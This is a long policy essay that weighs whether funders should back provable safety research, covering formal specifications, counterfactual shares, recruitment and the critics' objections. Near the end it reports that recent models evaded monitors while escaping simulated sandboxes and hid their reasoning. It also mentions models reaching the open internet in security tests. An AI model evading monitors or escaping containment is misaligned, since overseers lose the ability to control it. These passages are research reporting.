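| World models | Mainly ARIA | Programme ends in 2027; one related Amazon award | Yes |
| Tools for human review | ARIA and the European Innovation Council | ARIA's toolkit; Cryspen's Spectrum | Probably |
| Upkeep of open infrastructure | Donors, volunteers and some companies | Patches known for one in eight flaws that Anthropic disclosed | Yes |
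| Verification of software with no paying owner | AI companies, by choice | 123 libraries; Amazon's award to Gu | Proofs no, adoption yes |

### Why companies leave gaps

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published specification is a public good in this sense. Suppose a precise account of what an agent's sandbox must prevent would cost £1 million to write and would save each of 50 companies £100,000. Together they would save £5 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose £900,000, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay. These figures, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.

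The problem is less serious when one user is big enough to benefit even after paying the whole cost. Amazon says it supports Lean outside the company because customers, auditors and regulators can trust a proof more easily if they can inspect the tools behind it, and because a larger community produces more libraries that Amazon's own engineers can use. Neither benefit depends on charging for Lean.

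Harmonic and Axiom, together valued at about $3 billion, also rely on Lean. Harmonic has contributed through a donation, but the amount is not public. A funder should therefore ask what Amazon and the start-ups already plan to support before paying for more work on Lean. The case for a grant is strongest when the work meets a need that the companies share but none of them values enough to meet alone.

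Cheap proofs also change the value of specifications. Two inputs are complements if a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Suppose a verified component would be worth £60,000 to its users, but its specification costs £30,000 to write and review and its proof costs £100,000, so nobody verifies it. A tool that halved the cost of the specification would make no difference, because verification would still cost £115,000.

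If AI then reduces the cost of the proof to £5,000, the component becomes worth verifying, and the tool saves £15,000 on each verification. It also makes verification worthwhile for components worth between £20,000 and £35,000. Private investment in proof search therefore makes some public spending on specifications more valuable.

This argument depends on specifications remaining hard to produce. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI translated a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Lean accepts any conclusion under an impossible condition, so the translated statement was easy to prove even though the original was false.

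They also cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5 per cent faithfully. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written software specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers believe specifications need expert help. But the figures come from other researchers and fit what Buzzard found in mathematics.

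AI may improve at this work as quickly as it improved at proofs. If it does, the scarce input will be human decisions about what a system should be allowed to do, and what happened to ARIA's machine learning grant could also happen to a grant for specification tools. A funder can reduce that risk by paying for work with a short deadline, or for records of what people want, which better AI could use rather than replace.

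### Whether customers will pay for specifications

Companies may write the missing specifications on their own once customers ask for them. Pramaana is betting on this. Its product returns an AI's answer only if it can prove the answer correct under the rules of a domain, starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. To sell a check on tax advice, the company first has to formalize the tax rules. A foundation that did the same work would mostly be paying for something Pramaana's investors would otherwise fund.

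According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Amazon already uses Lean for Cedar, its language for access rules, for software that protects individuals' privacy in shared data, and for Waimea, a compiler for its Trainium AI chips. Machine learning compilers are among the least verified parts of AI infrastructure, so commercial funding may be closing even this gap.

The argument works well for harms that fall on the buyer. A bank will pay for a specification that stops an AI agent from making unauthorised transfers, because the bank would lose the money. It has much less reason to pay for one that stops the agent from attacking a hospital's computers or copying itself onto them. The hospital would suffer the damage, but it isn't the one buying from Pramaana or Amazon.

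If courts or regulators held the bank liable for damage its agent did elsewhere, it would start asking suppliers for stronger specifications. Insurers might ask on its behalf. Liability could work for frequent, moderate harms, which leave identifiable victims and produce enough claims for insurers to price the risk. It would work poorly for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible, or that happens before anyone has made a claim.

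Customers may also not ask for specifications to be public. A company that spends heavily on formalizing tax rules may keep them secret so that competitors can't use them. Outsiders then can't check the rules for omissions, and another company has to repeat the work. A grant could pay for publication, independent review and a version that works with several provers, which would cost much less than writing the same rules again.

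A funder can estimate the counterfactual share by asking who loses money if nobody writes the specification. The share should be low if that is a company that could easily pay for the specification itself. A share of 0.5 is easier to defend if the losses would be spread over thousands of people who have no contract with the developer.

### Choosing how to spend £1 million

Suppose a foundation can spend £1 million on proof search or on specifications for AI agents. It sets c, the counterfactual share, at 0.05 for proof search and 0.5 for specifications. If the two grants are equally likely to succeed and the foundation weights both kinds of benefit equally, proof search is the better choice only if its benefit would be more than ten times that of specifications.

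Proof search is more likely to succeed, which narrows the gap. Suppose q, the chance of producing a result that somebody uses, is 0.9 for proof search and 0.5 for specifications. The specification grant, with a benefit of 20 units, contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 units. The proof search grant contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of its benefit, so it needs a benefit of about 111 units to match, or 5.6 times that of the specification grant.

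| c for proof search | c for specifications | Benefit ratio at which the grants are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The last row is the case where customers pay for specifications as readily as investors pay for provers. The foundation should then prefer proof search, even if its benefit is somewhat smaller, because proof search is more likely to succeed. So the case for specifications depends heavily on choosing ones that companies would not write anyway.

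A benefit 5.6 times as large is conceivable, because one improvement to a prover can help everyone who uses it, while a specification for one kind of agent helps only the companies that use that kind. If 1,000 projects use the prover and 50 use the specification, proof search is the better choice if each project gains more than 28 per cent as much from the improved prover as from the specification.

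The foundation has to estimate that gain for the improvement £1 million would buy, not for theorem provers in general. At $1.25 to the pound, its grant would equal about 0.2 per cent of what the four start-ups have raised. A slightly better general prover is unlikely to help each project much. A grant for something that provers handle badly, such as proofs about neural controllers or uncertain physical systems, could help more. It might also have a higher counterfactual share, because fewer customers want those proofs today.

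### Whether funding provers speeds up AI

Another objection is that better theorem proving makes AI more capable in general. Formal proofs suit reinforcement learning because a checker can grade millions of attempts automatically, so the model can learn from problems too difficult or numerous for people to mark.

Some supporters of Lean count its use in training more capable AI among its successes. Amazon Science credits AI-generated Lean proofs with helping to train models that make fewer errors and can now solve research-level problems. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of combining Lean with reinforcement learning. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* gives "mathematical superintelligence" as the company's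 goal. A safety funder who fears faster AI progress has good reason to hesitate before joining these investors.

The usual reply is that AI companies will train on proofs anyway. That is probably true, but a funder who uses it must apply the same counterfactual share to the benefits and the harms. If h is the harm from faster AI progress, in the same units as the benefit, the grant's contribution is

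q × c × (b − h) × r

A low c makes both the benefit and the harm small, but it can't turn a harmful grant into a good one, because the contribution is negative whenever h is larger than b. In the example, b − h for proof search must now exceed 111 units. If the foundation puts the harm at 30, the benefit must exceed 141.

Specification work can also do harm, because AI companies can use a large public collection of specifications to train models to write correct code. If that harm were 4 units, the value of the specification grant would fall from 5 units to 4. The grant is attractive because a large share of the work would not happen without it, but this also makes the funder more responsible for the work's harms. Better proof checkers raise a similar problem, because fixing a bug that lets a checker accept false proofs also gives models a more reliable reward to learn from.

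It is hard to say how large h should be. General-purpose models such as Claude now write many of the longest proofs, which suggests that general ability helps with theorem proving. That doesn't show how much practice at proofs improves a model's other abilities, such as designing experiments or running a long software project. Amazon's statement is relevant, but Amazon is promoting Lean and doesn't compare models trained with and without it.

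An AI company could measure the effect by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on Lean proofs and the other on ordinary mathematics and code. The company could then compare them on tasks that involve no formal proof. If the copies performed about equally well, h would be small for most grants in this field. If the copy trained on proofs did much better, the objection would apply to proof search, checkers, and any specifications or libraries that a company could turn into training tasks.

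Until somebody publishes such a comparison, a funder worried about acceleration can favour work that adds little to training. For example, the funder could pay maintainers to release patches or pay people to review the definitions in an existing library. Investors are unlikely to pay for either task. World models are harder to classify, because a company could use an accurate simulator to train agents as well as to check their plans.

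## Recruiting formal methods researchers into AI safety

Some researchers funded to work on specifications or world models may stay in AI safety after the grant ends. Their later work is a separate return on the money, and it doesn't depend on anyone reaching a full guarantee. A funder should count only that later work as a benefit of recruitment, because the grant's estimated value already includes what the researchers produce during it.

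Suppose the $10 million grant from the earlier example employs 11 people for three years, at about $300,000 each a year. The foundation guesses that 30 per cent of them would otherwise never have worked on AI safety, and that half of those will stay for five years after the grant ends. That comes to about eight extra person-years. If each is worth one unit after subtracting the salary and the value of the work the person gave up, the recruits add about 8 units, slightly more than specifications and world models together. These numbers are illustrative. The estimate also depends on somebody paying the later salaries, which is doubtful in guaranteed safe AI, where most of the known funding ends in 2027.

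### The size of the talent pool

Every four years, ten conferences on logic in computer science meet as the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC). *FLoC 2026* (2026), from INESC-ID, the Portuguese institute that co-organised the latest one, reports a record attendance of more than 2,100 people from 70 countries. Blazy's *Report on POPL 2026* says about 700 people attended POPL, an annual conference on the principles of programming languages, in January. The two audiences overlap, and many researchers and company engineers attended neither. If a third to a half of active researchers went to FLoC, which is a guess, the community has roughly 4,000 to 6,000 people. Some of them study scheduling problems or ways of representing knowledge and have never verified a program.

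Membership lists would give a lower figure. In *A message regarding FLoC and SIGLOG* (Alur and Dawar, 2026), the new chair of SIGLOG, the professional group behind FLoC, admits that its membership does not reflect the size of the community. A year earlier, SIGLOG had faced dissolution or a merger because of financial difficulties, which it has since resolved.

Few people can write long proofs about real software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people worldwide can write proofs like those about seL4. In the early 1980s, probably fewer than 200 people had comparable training, so the number may have grown very little in 40 years.

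Nobody seems to have counted how many formal methods researchers now work on AI safety. The estimate of 10 to 100 full-time workers in guaranteed safe AI includes some who came from other fields. Even if all 100 had come from formal methods, they would be about 2 per cent of a community of 5,000. But some senior researchers are interested. Rajeev Alur, who chaired FLoC, co-wrote a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop about safe AI, and Shallow Review lists that report among the field's outputs.

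### Grants, fellowships and career advice

ARIA has probably brought in the largest group. ARIA and its archived list name 24 leaders for 21 of the programme's 22 theory projects, mostly academics who work on logic, probability or category theory. At least one, Vanessa Kosoy, was already an AI safety researcher. An academic can lead a project in a few hours a week, so the number of leaders is a poor measure of how much work has moved. If each of the 24 gave a fifth of their time, ARIA would have gained the equivalent of about five full-time researchers, compared with about 19 if each gave four-fifths. The programme's call for software tools offers to fund more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time and to let early-career researchers lead projects, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*. Both terms make a lasting move into AI safety more likely.

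ARIA has since committed £22 million to its eight cybersecurity projects. It hopes they will build "durable UK capability at the intersection of formal methods and AI", so it too counts people among the benefits of its funding.

The non-profit Atlas Computing looks for people with established careers. Its chief technology officer, Daniel Windham, helped lead development of STITCHES, a DARPA toolchain for connecting separate systems. He will help build an AI tool for writing and checking formal specifications, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*. Atlas Computing's hiring notice for three to seven strategists lists a salary of $140,000 to about $200,000 a year. The strategists would help plan new organisations and find an experienced professional to take charge of each problem. Recruiting experienced people could suit formal methods well, because a bright graduate can't easily replace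 a mid-career engineer who has delivered a verified system.

Atlas also supports a fellowship in secure program synthesis, which means using AI to generate programs along with strong evidence that they are secure. According to Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, fellows need no particular background but must commit at least eight hours a week. The work is unpaid by default, though applicants can request a stipend. The fellowship has 14 mentors and lasts four months, so a fellow who does the minimum will spend about 140 hours on it. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a general AI safety programme in which 120 fellows and 100 mentors work together full time for 10 to 12 weeks, or 400 to 480 hours at 40 hours a week. The smaller fellowship lets people find out whether they like the work without committing much time, but it is too short to retrain them.

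The UK's Alignment Project draws on a much broader group of researchers. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that applications to its first round came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. More than 700 applications failed. The people who submitted them had already planned a project on alignment, so some may be easier to recruit than people who have never considered the subject.

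Career advisers noticed formal verification before most funders did. In 2020 the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours suggested that better proof assistants might help with both AI safety and cybersecurity, but said it had not looked into the idea much. In 2021 a proof assistant user who examined the suggestion estimated a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that working on proof assistants was not a good way to reduce existential risk from AI. A researcher who had worked on machine learning for formal verification before moving to alignment replied that, in their view, most people who would be good at verification could do more good by working on alignment directly.

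### What recruits bring

People trained in formal methods are used to asking what a safety claim assumes. Quinn Dougherty, who applies formal methods to AI security, explains in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* that a proof leaves an attacker two kinds of weakness to exploit: a specification that does not fit the world, or a side channel, such as timing, that the proof leaves out. A researcher can look for both in a system that has no proof. In the security tests where Claude models reached the open internet, everyone had relied on the network being isolated, and it was not. Somebody who had written isolation theorems would probably have listed that assumption and asked who had checked it.

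Experience with failed definitions is also valuable. Cryptographers have spent decades refining what it means for a system to be secure, and they still find that attackers can break schemes that were proven secure, because the definition was wrong. A recruit who has seen this happen is less likely to accept a neat formula for "harm".

Some recruits know how to organise a large project. Kathleen Fisher ran HACMS and now heads ARIA, whose cybersecurity projects pair builders with attackers, as HACMS did. She was at the research organisation RAND when she appeared on Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* in December 2025. Recruits can also bring in others. Agustín Martínez Suñé, ARIA's science and technology lead, helps run a fellowship for new AI safety researchers. Before taking the ARIA role, he earned a doctorate in computer science in Buenos Aires and did research at Oxford.

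These skills apply most directly to the software around a model. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* describes muInference, a project that runs a small AI system on top of seL4. A kernel specialist could contribute to such a project in the first week, but would need much longer to become useful in interpretability or the study of deceptive behaviour, which deal with trained networks that have no specification.

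### Retraining, relabelling and rival employers

If retraining takes six months at $300,000 a year, it costs $150,000 per person. Six months is a tenth of the time a recruit spends in the field if they stay five years, but half if they leave after one.

Another risk is that researchers keep their old subject and change only its label. The University of Oxford says that one of its ARIA projects builds on the "established area of certificate synthesis", and that another uses a new theory of probabilistic session types, which are rules for how programs communicate when their behaviour is uncertain. Of the 21 theory projects, at least eight mention safe AI, machine learning or neural networks in their titles. Titles are weak evidence, and ARIA had a good reason to pay mathematicians for their usual work, because its modelling language needed it. A funder can fund such work on its merits, but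 it should not also count the researchers as recruits unless they later choose a problem because it matters for AI safety.

Companies also want formal methods researchers. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026), investors are pressing mathematics companies to move into program synthesis. The cybersecurity company Cogent has a fellowship for recent PhDs who want to combine AI with formal methods, and its suggested topics include checking the tool calls that agents make. A fellow who works on that topic would still contribute something to AI safety. But the newsletter assumes that advances in program synthesis will not be applied to AI security by default, since customers may want other things first.

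People in formal methods also began moving towards AI before safety funders took much interest. Garavel (2020) reported in *The expert survey on formal methods* that companies were giving many of their formal methods engineers new priorities, especially in AI. Some of the people a grant appears to recruit would therefore have moved to AI anyway, though not necessarily to safety.

In *AI security via formal methods*, Quinn Dougherty worries about helping people win fellowships and funding when they may then join a leading AI company anyway. Whether that is a failure depends on the job they take there. An employee who verifies the sandbox for a company's agents may do more for safety than an academic with a grant, while one who trains stronger theorem provers may mainly advance capabilities.

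### When AI learns the skill

Kleppmann attributes the shortage of proof writers to the arcane knowledge that each proof system demands. AI has turned out to be good at handling such knowledge. Miyazono suggested in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (February 2025) that AI might soon make up for the shortage of specialists. The expert at Galois who tried a coding agent on proofs foresaw a world that doesn't need experts. Claude has since written about 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* mentions recruiting AI to build high-assurance systems.

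A student who followed the 2020 career advice and started a doctorate that autumn would have finished around the time coding agents began to complete proof steps. If the student had mainly learned to write proofs that Isabelle accepts, much of that training would now be of little use. Learning to find missing requirements would have been more useful, since AI is still unreliable at it. Funders should therefore recruit people for their judgement about what to prove, and should ask candidates for an example of a specification they found to be wrong.

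### Checking a recruitment grant

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who would not have come otherwise? The funder should ask what each candidate would do without the grant, and give little credit for anyone who already has an offer to do similar work.
2. What will the person do if guarantees fail? A good plan names a second job, such as reviewing safety cases or designing agent sandboxes, and gives the person some experience of it during the grant.
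3. How will the work change? If the research plan could follow directly from the candidate's last three papers, the grant is buying research and not a recruit.
4. Who will pay the person afterwards? Without a likely employer, a two-year grant may only interrupt a career.
5. What will the funder measure after two years? It should choose the measure before the grant starts and keep in touch with people who leave.

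Existing programmes measure this unevenly. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from it, but some of them would have published good research elsewhere. Apart Research quotes a former fellow, now at Anthropic, who credits its programme with saving 1.5 to 2 years of career progress. This addresses what would have happened without the programme, but it is one grateful person's estimate. Apart says that it has kept only limited data on people who attended its local hackathons and that it is improving this.

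How success is measured can also steer recruits away from safety. Atlas Computing's job advertisement for a *Formal Verification and AI Research Lead* lists advancing the use of machine learning to speed up formal verification as the first measure of success. AI companies are now doing that with far more money. Better measures would be whether an AI developer uses a specification the recruit wrote, or whether the recruit found a false assumption in a real safety case and somebody fixed it.

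A funder can estimate the counterfactual share, c, by comparing the people it chose with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose a £1 million programme takes 20 people, and ten of them work on AI safety two years later. If six of the 20 best rejected applicants do too, the programme probably added four people, at £250,000 each, and c is 0.4. With groups this small, a difference of four could easily be due to chance, so several programmes would have to ask the same questions and pool the answers.

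## Why funders and researchers rank the research differently

People who know provable safety research well still disagree about whether to fund it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but he declined their offer of co-authorship because he disagreed with many of the paper's central claims. He still supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author, has since bet him $1,000 that a small demonstration of the approach would succeed. Both men know the proposal in detail, so their disagreement comes mostly from other beliefs, such as how much time is left and what counts as evidence.

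### What the critics object to

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool with about a million users, so he doesn't object to writing down what software should do.

Most supporters now agree that neural networks are far too large for any verifier. Dougherty, in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, calls proofs about the network itself a nonstarter. In the 2024 experiments that persuaded him, the computation needed for a proof about a toy network grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much computation. Gatekeeper designs avoid this problem by checking the network's proposed actions.

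Hatfield-Dodds replies that a gatekeeper only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong. He welcomes AI that writes verified software, but he doubts that such software can replace general AI, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks. Anyone can also turn a question-answering tool into an agent with a short loop that prompts it for the next action and carries it out.

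One of his later comments, under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is harder to answer. He complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the idea's feasibility, and about near-future general AI when they explain its importance. In the funder's formula, this means taking p from one project and F from another. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 30 per cent chance of guaranteeing a grid controller, worth 20 units, and a 0.1 per cent chance of guaranteeing a general AI, worth 1,000. The expected values are 6 units for the first project and 1 unit for the second. Multiplying the first project's 30 per cent by the second's 1,000 units gives 300 units, which is not the expected value of either.

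Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which the same essay quotes at length, is mainly about the physical world. Dickson argues that any proof will describe a severely simplified picture of reality and will hold for short periods at best. Buyers also can't tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, and objects to promising a rate of zero.

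Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI never promised 100 per cent safety. That is true of her version, but Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* (2023) that he wants harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics. Dickson's criticism therefore applies much more to some supporters than to others.

### One machine, three specifications

A proposal's difficulty can depend heavily on its specification. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, should need a proof of safety before they run. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson similarly objects that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

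Ammann proposes a weaker test, in which software would compare every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too. It is much easier than simulating a body, but it still requires a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how viral proteins interact with them.

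Omohundro says that he and Tegmark always meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to judge which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the proof would show only that the machine refuses everything else. Engineers could attempt this now, since it requires no new biology. But it is access control, which protects people only as well as the board chooses. As proposals become more feasible, they look more like the spillovers and less like a full guarantee.

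### How the supporters differ

Ammann makes the fairly modest claim that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment before anyone knows whether it will succeed. She intends the approach for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover new physics and exploit it. She wants to contain such systems and still get useful work from them.

Omohundro makes the stronger claim that formal models are the only practical way to be sure that infrastructure will withstand AI attacks. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he says that proofs don't make security easy, but that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit its flaws.

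Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI and mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's talk, values proofs because they narrow the search for errors. If every module and every connection between modules meets its specification, any remaining error must be in the world model or the specification itself. The commenter expects reducing those errors to an acceptable level to be easier than solving the conceptual problems of alignment.

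Dougherty accepts that a large gap will remain between specifications and the world, and treats proofs as one layer of defence among several. An AI control researcher once told him that their survival plan relied heavily on the login protocol SSH, and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. A proof about SSH would help that researcher even if nobody ever proves anything about a general AI. Omohundro has told Dougherty he would rather close the gap than fully embrace defence in depth. So a funder who no longer expects full guarantees would reject most of Omohundro's case for the research but could still accept almost all of Dougherty's.

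In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms, then having AI rewrite those algorithms as verified software. People would run the software instead of the network. He conjectures that AI can turn more of its knowledge into code as it becomes more intelligent. If he is right, the method would work better as AI becomes more dangerous. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competition applies too, because a company could gain an advantage by running the network directly.

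### A bet about a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists 14 groups of projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would attempt the lock or that the attempt would fail.

Hatfield-Dodds wins unless a verified design and at least three working copies exist by the end of 2026. Goldhaber wins if experts seriously try to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and fail. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the experts must be able to study it beforehand.

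At these stakes, Hatfield-Dodds breaks even if the lock has a 1 in 11 chance of success, or about 9 per cent. Goldhaber later wrote that his own estimate had fallen below 10 per cent because no relevant physical project had started in six months, so the two now hardly disagree about this lock.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence of how slowly physical projects start than of whether such a lock is possible. The discussion of the bet's terms is more informative. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. The participants left the definition to an arbiter because they expected any definition written in advance to have gaps.

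### Six questions that divide them

| Question | Term it affects | Answer that favours the research |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reach a full guarantee? | p | Yes, with a chance of a few per cent |
| How much time is left? | p and q | Enough to build it and get it adopted |
| Does resilience count as AI safety? | r | Yes, in full |
| What will arrive without grants? | c | Proofs, but not specifications or adoption |
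| Does theory count before a demonstration? | p and q | Yes, if funded tests are under way |
| Should planners assume a capable attacker? | F and b | Yes |

Recent evidence suggests that a full guarantee is unlikely, at least for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that no method meets all five of its criteria: rejecting every unsafe plan, approving every safe one, working at scale, matching the real meaning of the rules and leaving the agent useful. Monitoring during use is the most mature approach and the only one used commercially, but its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. In one study, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete tasks safely. These results are for existing methods only, so they can't show that a full guarantee is impossible.

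One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay thought the work would take at least a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but still worried about changing programmers' habits and replacing physical equipment.

Both were partly right. The 2024 essay reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs within about two years, and AI has since done better than that. The essay also described a future in which software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear once AI can generate verified replacements. That has not happened, and even many known flaws remain unpatched.

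The time left also affects which projects to choose. Suppose one plan delivers 2 units at the end of each of three years, while another delivers 10 units at the end of the third. If each year brings a 10 per cent chance that AI makes all later results useless, the first plan is worth 4.9 units and the second 7.3. If that chance is 40 per cent, the first is worth 2.4 and the second 2.2. This illustrative example shows why a funder who expects little time should prefer Ammann's "anytime" portfolio, which produces something useful at every stage, to a plan with one large, late result.

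Whether resilience counts is partly a question of values, which further research can't settle. Dougherty would count it. He argues that superintelligent AI could justify far more protection than ordinary attackers do, and that a power grid might therefore need defences that would be a waste of money against human criminals.

People are also doing more of this work without safety grants. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The builder, a formal methods specialist, warns that others might not get the same result. Even so, a funder should expect less benefit from paying a large team to verify ordinary software.

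Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A supporter replied that this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were already funding projects that could serve as tests. That reply is weaker now that ARIA has dropped some of the planned tests. Other funders can still pay for theory, but they should decide in advance what result would change their minds and set a deadline for it.

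ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the programme's work in the same way. One part is a long-term bet on theory and infrastructure, and the other applies today's tools to serious practical problems. A funder who shares Hatfield-Dodds's standard of evidence could support the practical work and wait for results before funding the theory.

In a 2023 talk, Tegmark explains why he reasons about the worst case. He argues that trying to prevent harm is not enough if a superintelligent adversary is looking for a way through. Suppose a filter fails on one input in a billion. A user who sends 1,000 random inputs has about a one in a million chance of triggering the failure, but an attacker who can search for the faulty input may succeed every time. Testing gives a good estimate of the random user's risk but little protection from the attacker. A proof covers both, unless the attacker finds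 a mistake in its assumptions.

People can expect the worst from superintelligence and still not ask for proofs. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and explains that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. Worst-case thinking makes a guarantee more valuable, but it can also make one less likely, since an attacker will look for every false assumption.

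### Rerunning the estimate

The illustrative grant's value falls from 39.3 units to 20.7 if the funder puts the chance of a full guarantee at 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If the funder also gives the spillovers only a fifth of their weight, the value falls to 4.9.

AI progress can also reduce the spillovers. Suppose the funder uses the lower contributions from earlier examples, 4.5 units for secure software and 0.9 for world models. If specifications still contribute 5, the spillovers total 10.4 units instead of 19.7. All figures are illustrative.

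| Chance of a full guarantee | Weight on spillovers | Original spillovers | After AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1 | 39.3 | 30.2 |
| 2 per cent | 0.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 20.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Suppose a rival project costs the same and is worth 15 units. With the original spillovers, the provable safety grant loses only if the funder both doubts the guarantee and gives little weight to resilience. After AI progress, the grant loses if the funder doubts the guarantee, even if they give resilience full weight. A funder who gives resilience full weight should then prefer the grant only if the chance of a full guarantee is above about 0.5 per cent.

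Nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance. A cautious funder could therefore choose only the parts of the programme that would still beat the rival at 0.1 per cent. Someone who firmly believes the chance is 2 per cent can reasonably fund all of it, but should recognise that the decision depends on that one number.

### What rival fields leave behind

The comparison is unfair if the funder expects provable safety research to miss its main aim but assumes that every rival will succeed. Interpretability researchers have recently become less ambitious too. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating a network's internal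 activity into text looks more feasible.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on those translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. The tools are a strong fallback because they concern AI directly and are in use. An outside grant may still add little, since Anthropic pays for much of this work itself.

Suppose the rival worth 15 units is an interpretability project. Ten units come from a 2 per cent chance of a full explanation worth 500, and the other five from tools that would be useful even without one. If the funder instead puts the chance of a full explanation at 0.1 per cent, the project is worth about 5.6 units. The provable safety grant, with the same 0.1 per cent chance of success and a weight of 0.2, is worth 4.9. The interpretability project is still worth more, but its lead falls from about ten units to less than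 one.

The two fields can also fail together. Tegmark and Omohundro expected to use interpretability alongside formal verification to build provably safe systems. If nobody can extract what a network has learned, their plan is less likely to work. Ammann's gatekeeper depends less on interpretability, because it checks a proposal without explaining the network that produced it.

Scalable oversight has a different weakness, because its results can stop applying as models change. People can now supervise some models by reading the reasoning they write out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows. In the institute's tests, recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes also evaded detection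 more often than earlier models when the monitor had access only to their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

If oversight falls behind AI capabilities, researchers will still have methods that they have tested for dividing difficult tasks, comparing rival arguments and recording what agents do. Those methods could help people supervise weaker models, or each other, but with each generation they would become less useful for controlling the newest systems. A sound proof about a sandbox, by contrast, still holds when the agent inside improves.

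Some formal methods researchers see their work as part of oversight rather than a rival to it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal methods are a form of scalable oversight, because a person can check a short statement while software checks the long proof behind it. This works when the question has an exact formal statement, so it is better suited to checking a sorting program than to judging a political strategy. A funder should avoid counting the benefit of such work twice, once for each field.

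Governance work may not achieve its main aim either. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because nobody knows how well existing legal and policy measures reduce catastrophic risks. If countries never agree on binding limits, governance work could still produce incident reports, audit methods, experienced officials and draft laws that a government could adopt after a disaster.

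Goldhaber and Omohundro make a similar case for their own field. They expect society to act only after AI has caused harm, and want detailed plans for secure infrastructure ready by then. Governance could also make rival fields more valuable, for example by requiring companies to install verified software or accept outside monitoring. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Field | Main aim that could fail | What would remain | Main limit |
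|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | A full guarantee | Verified software and specifications | Companies may produce much of it anyway |
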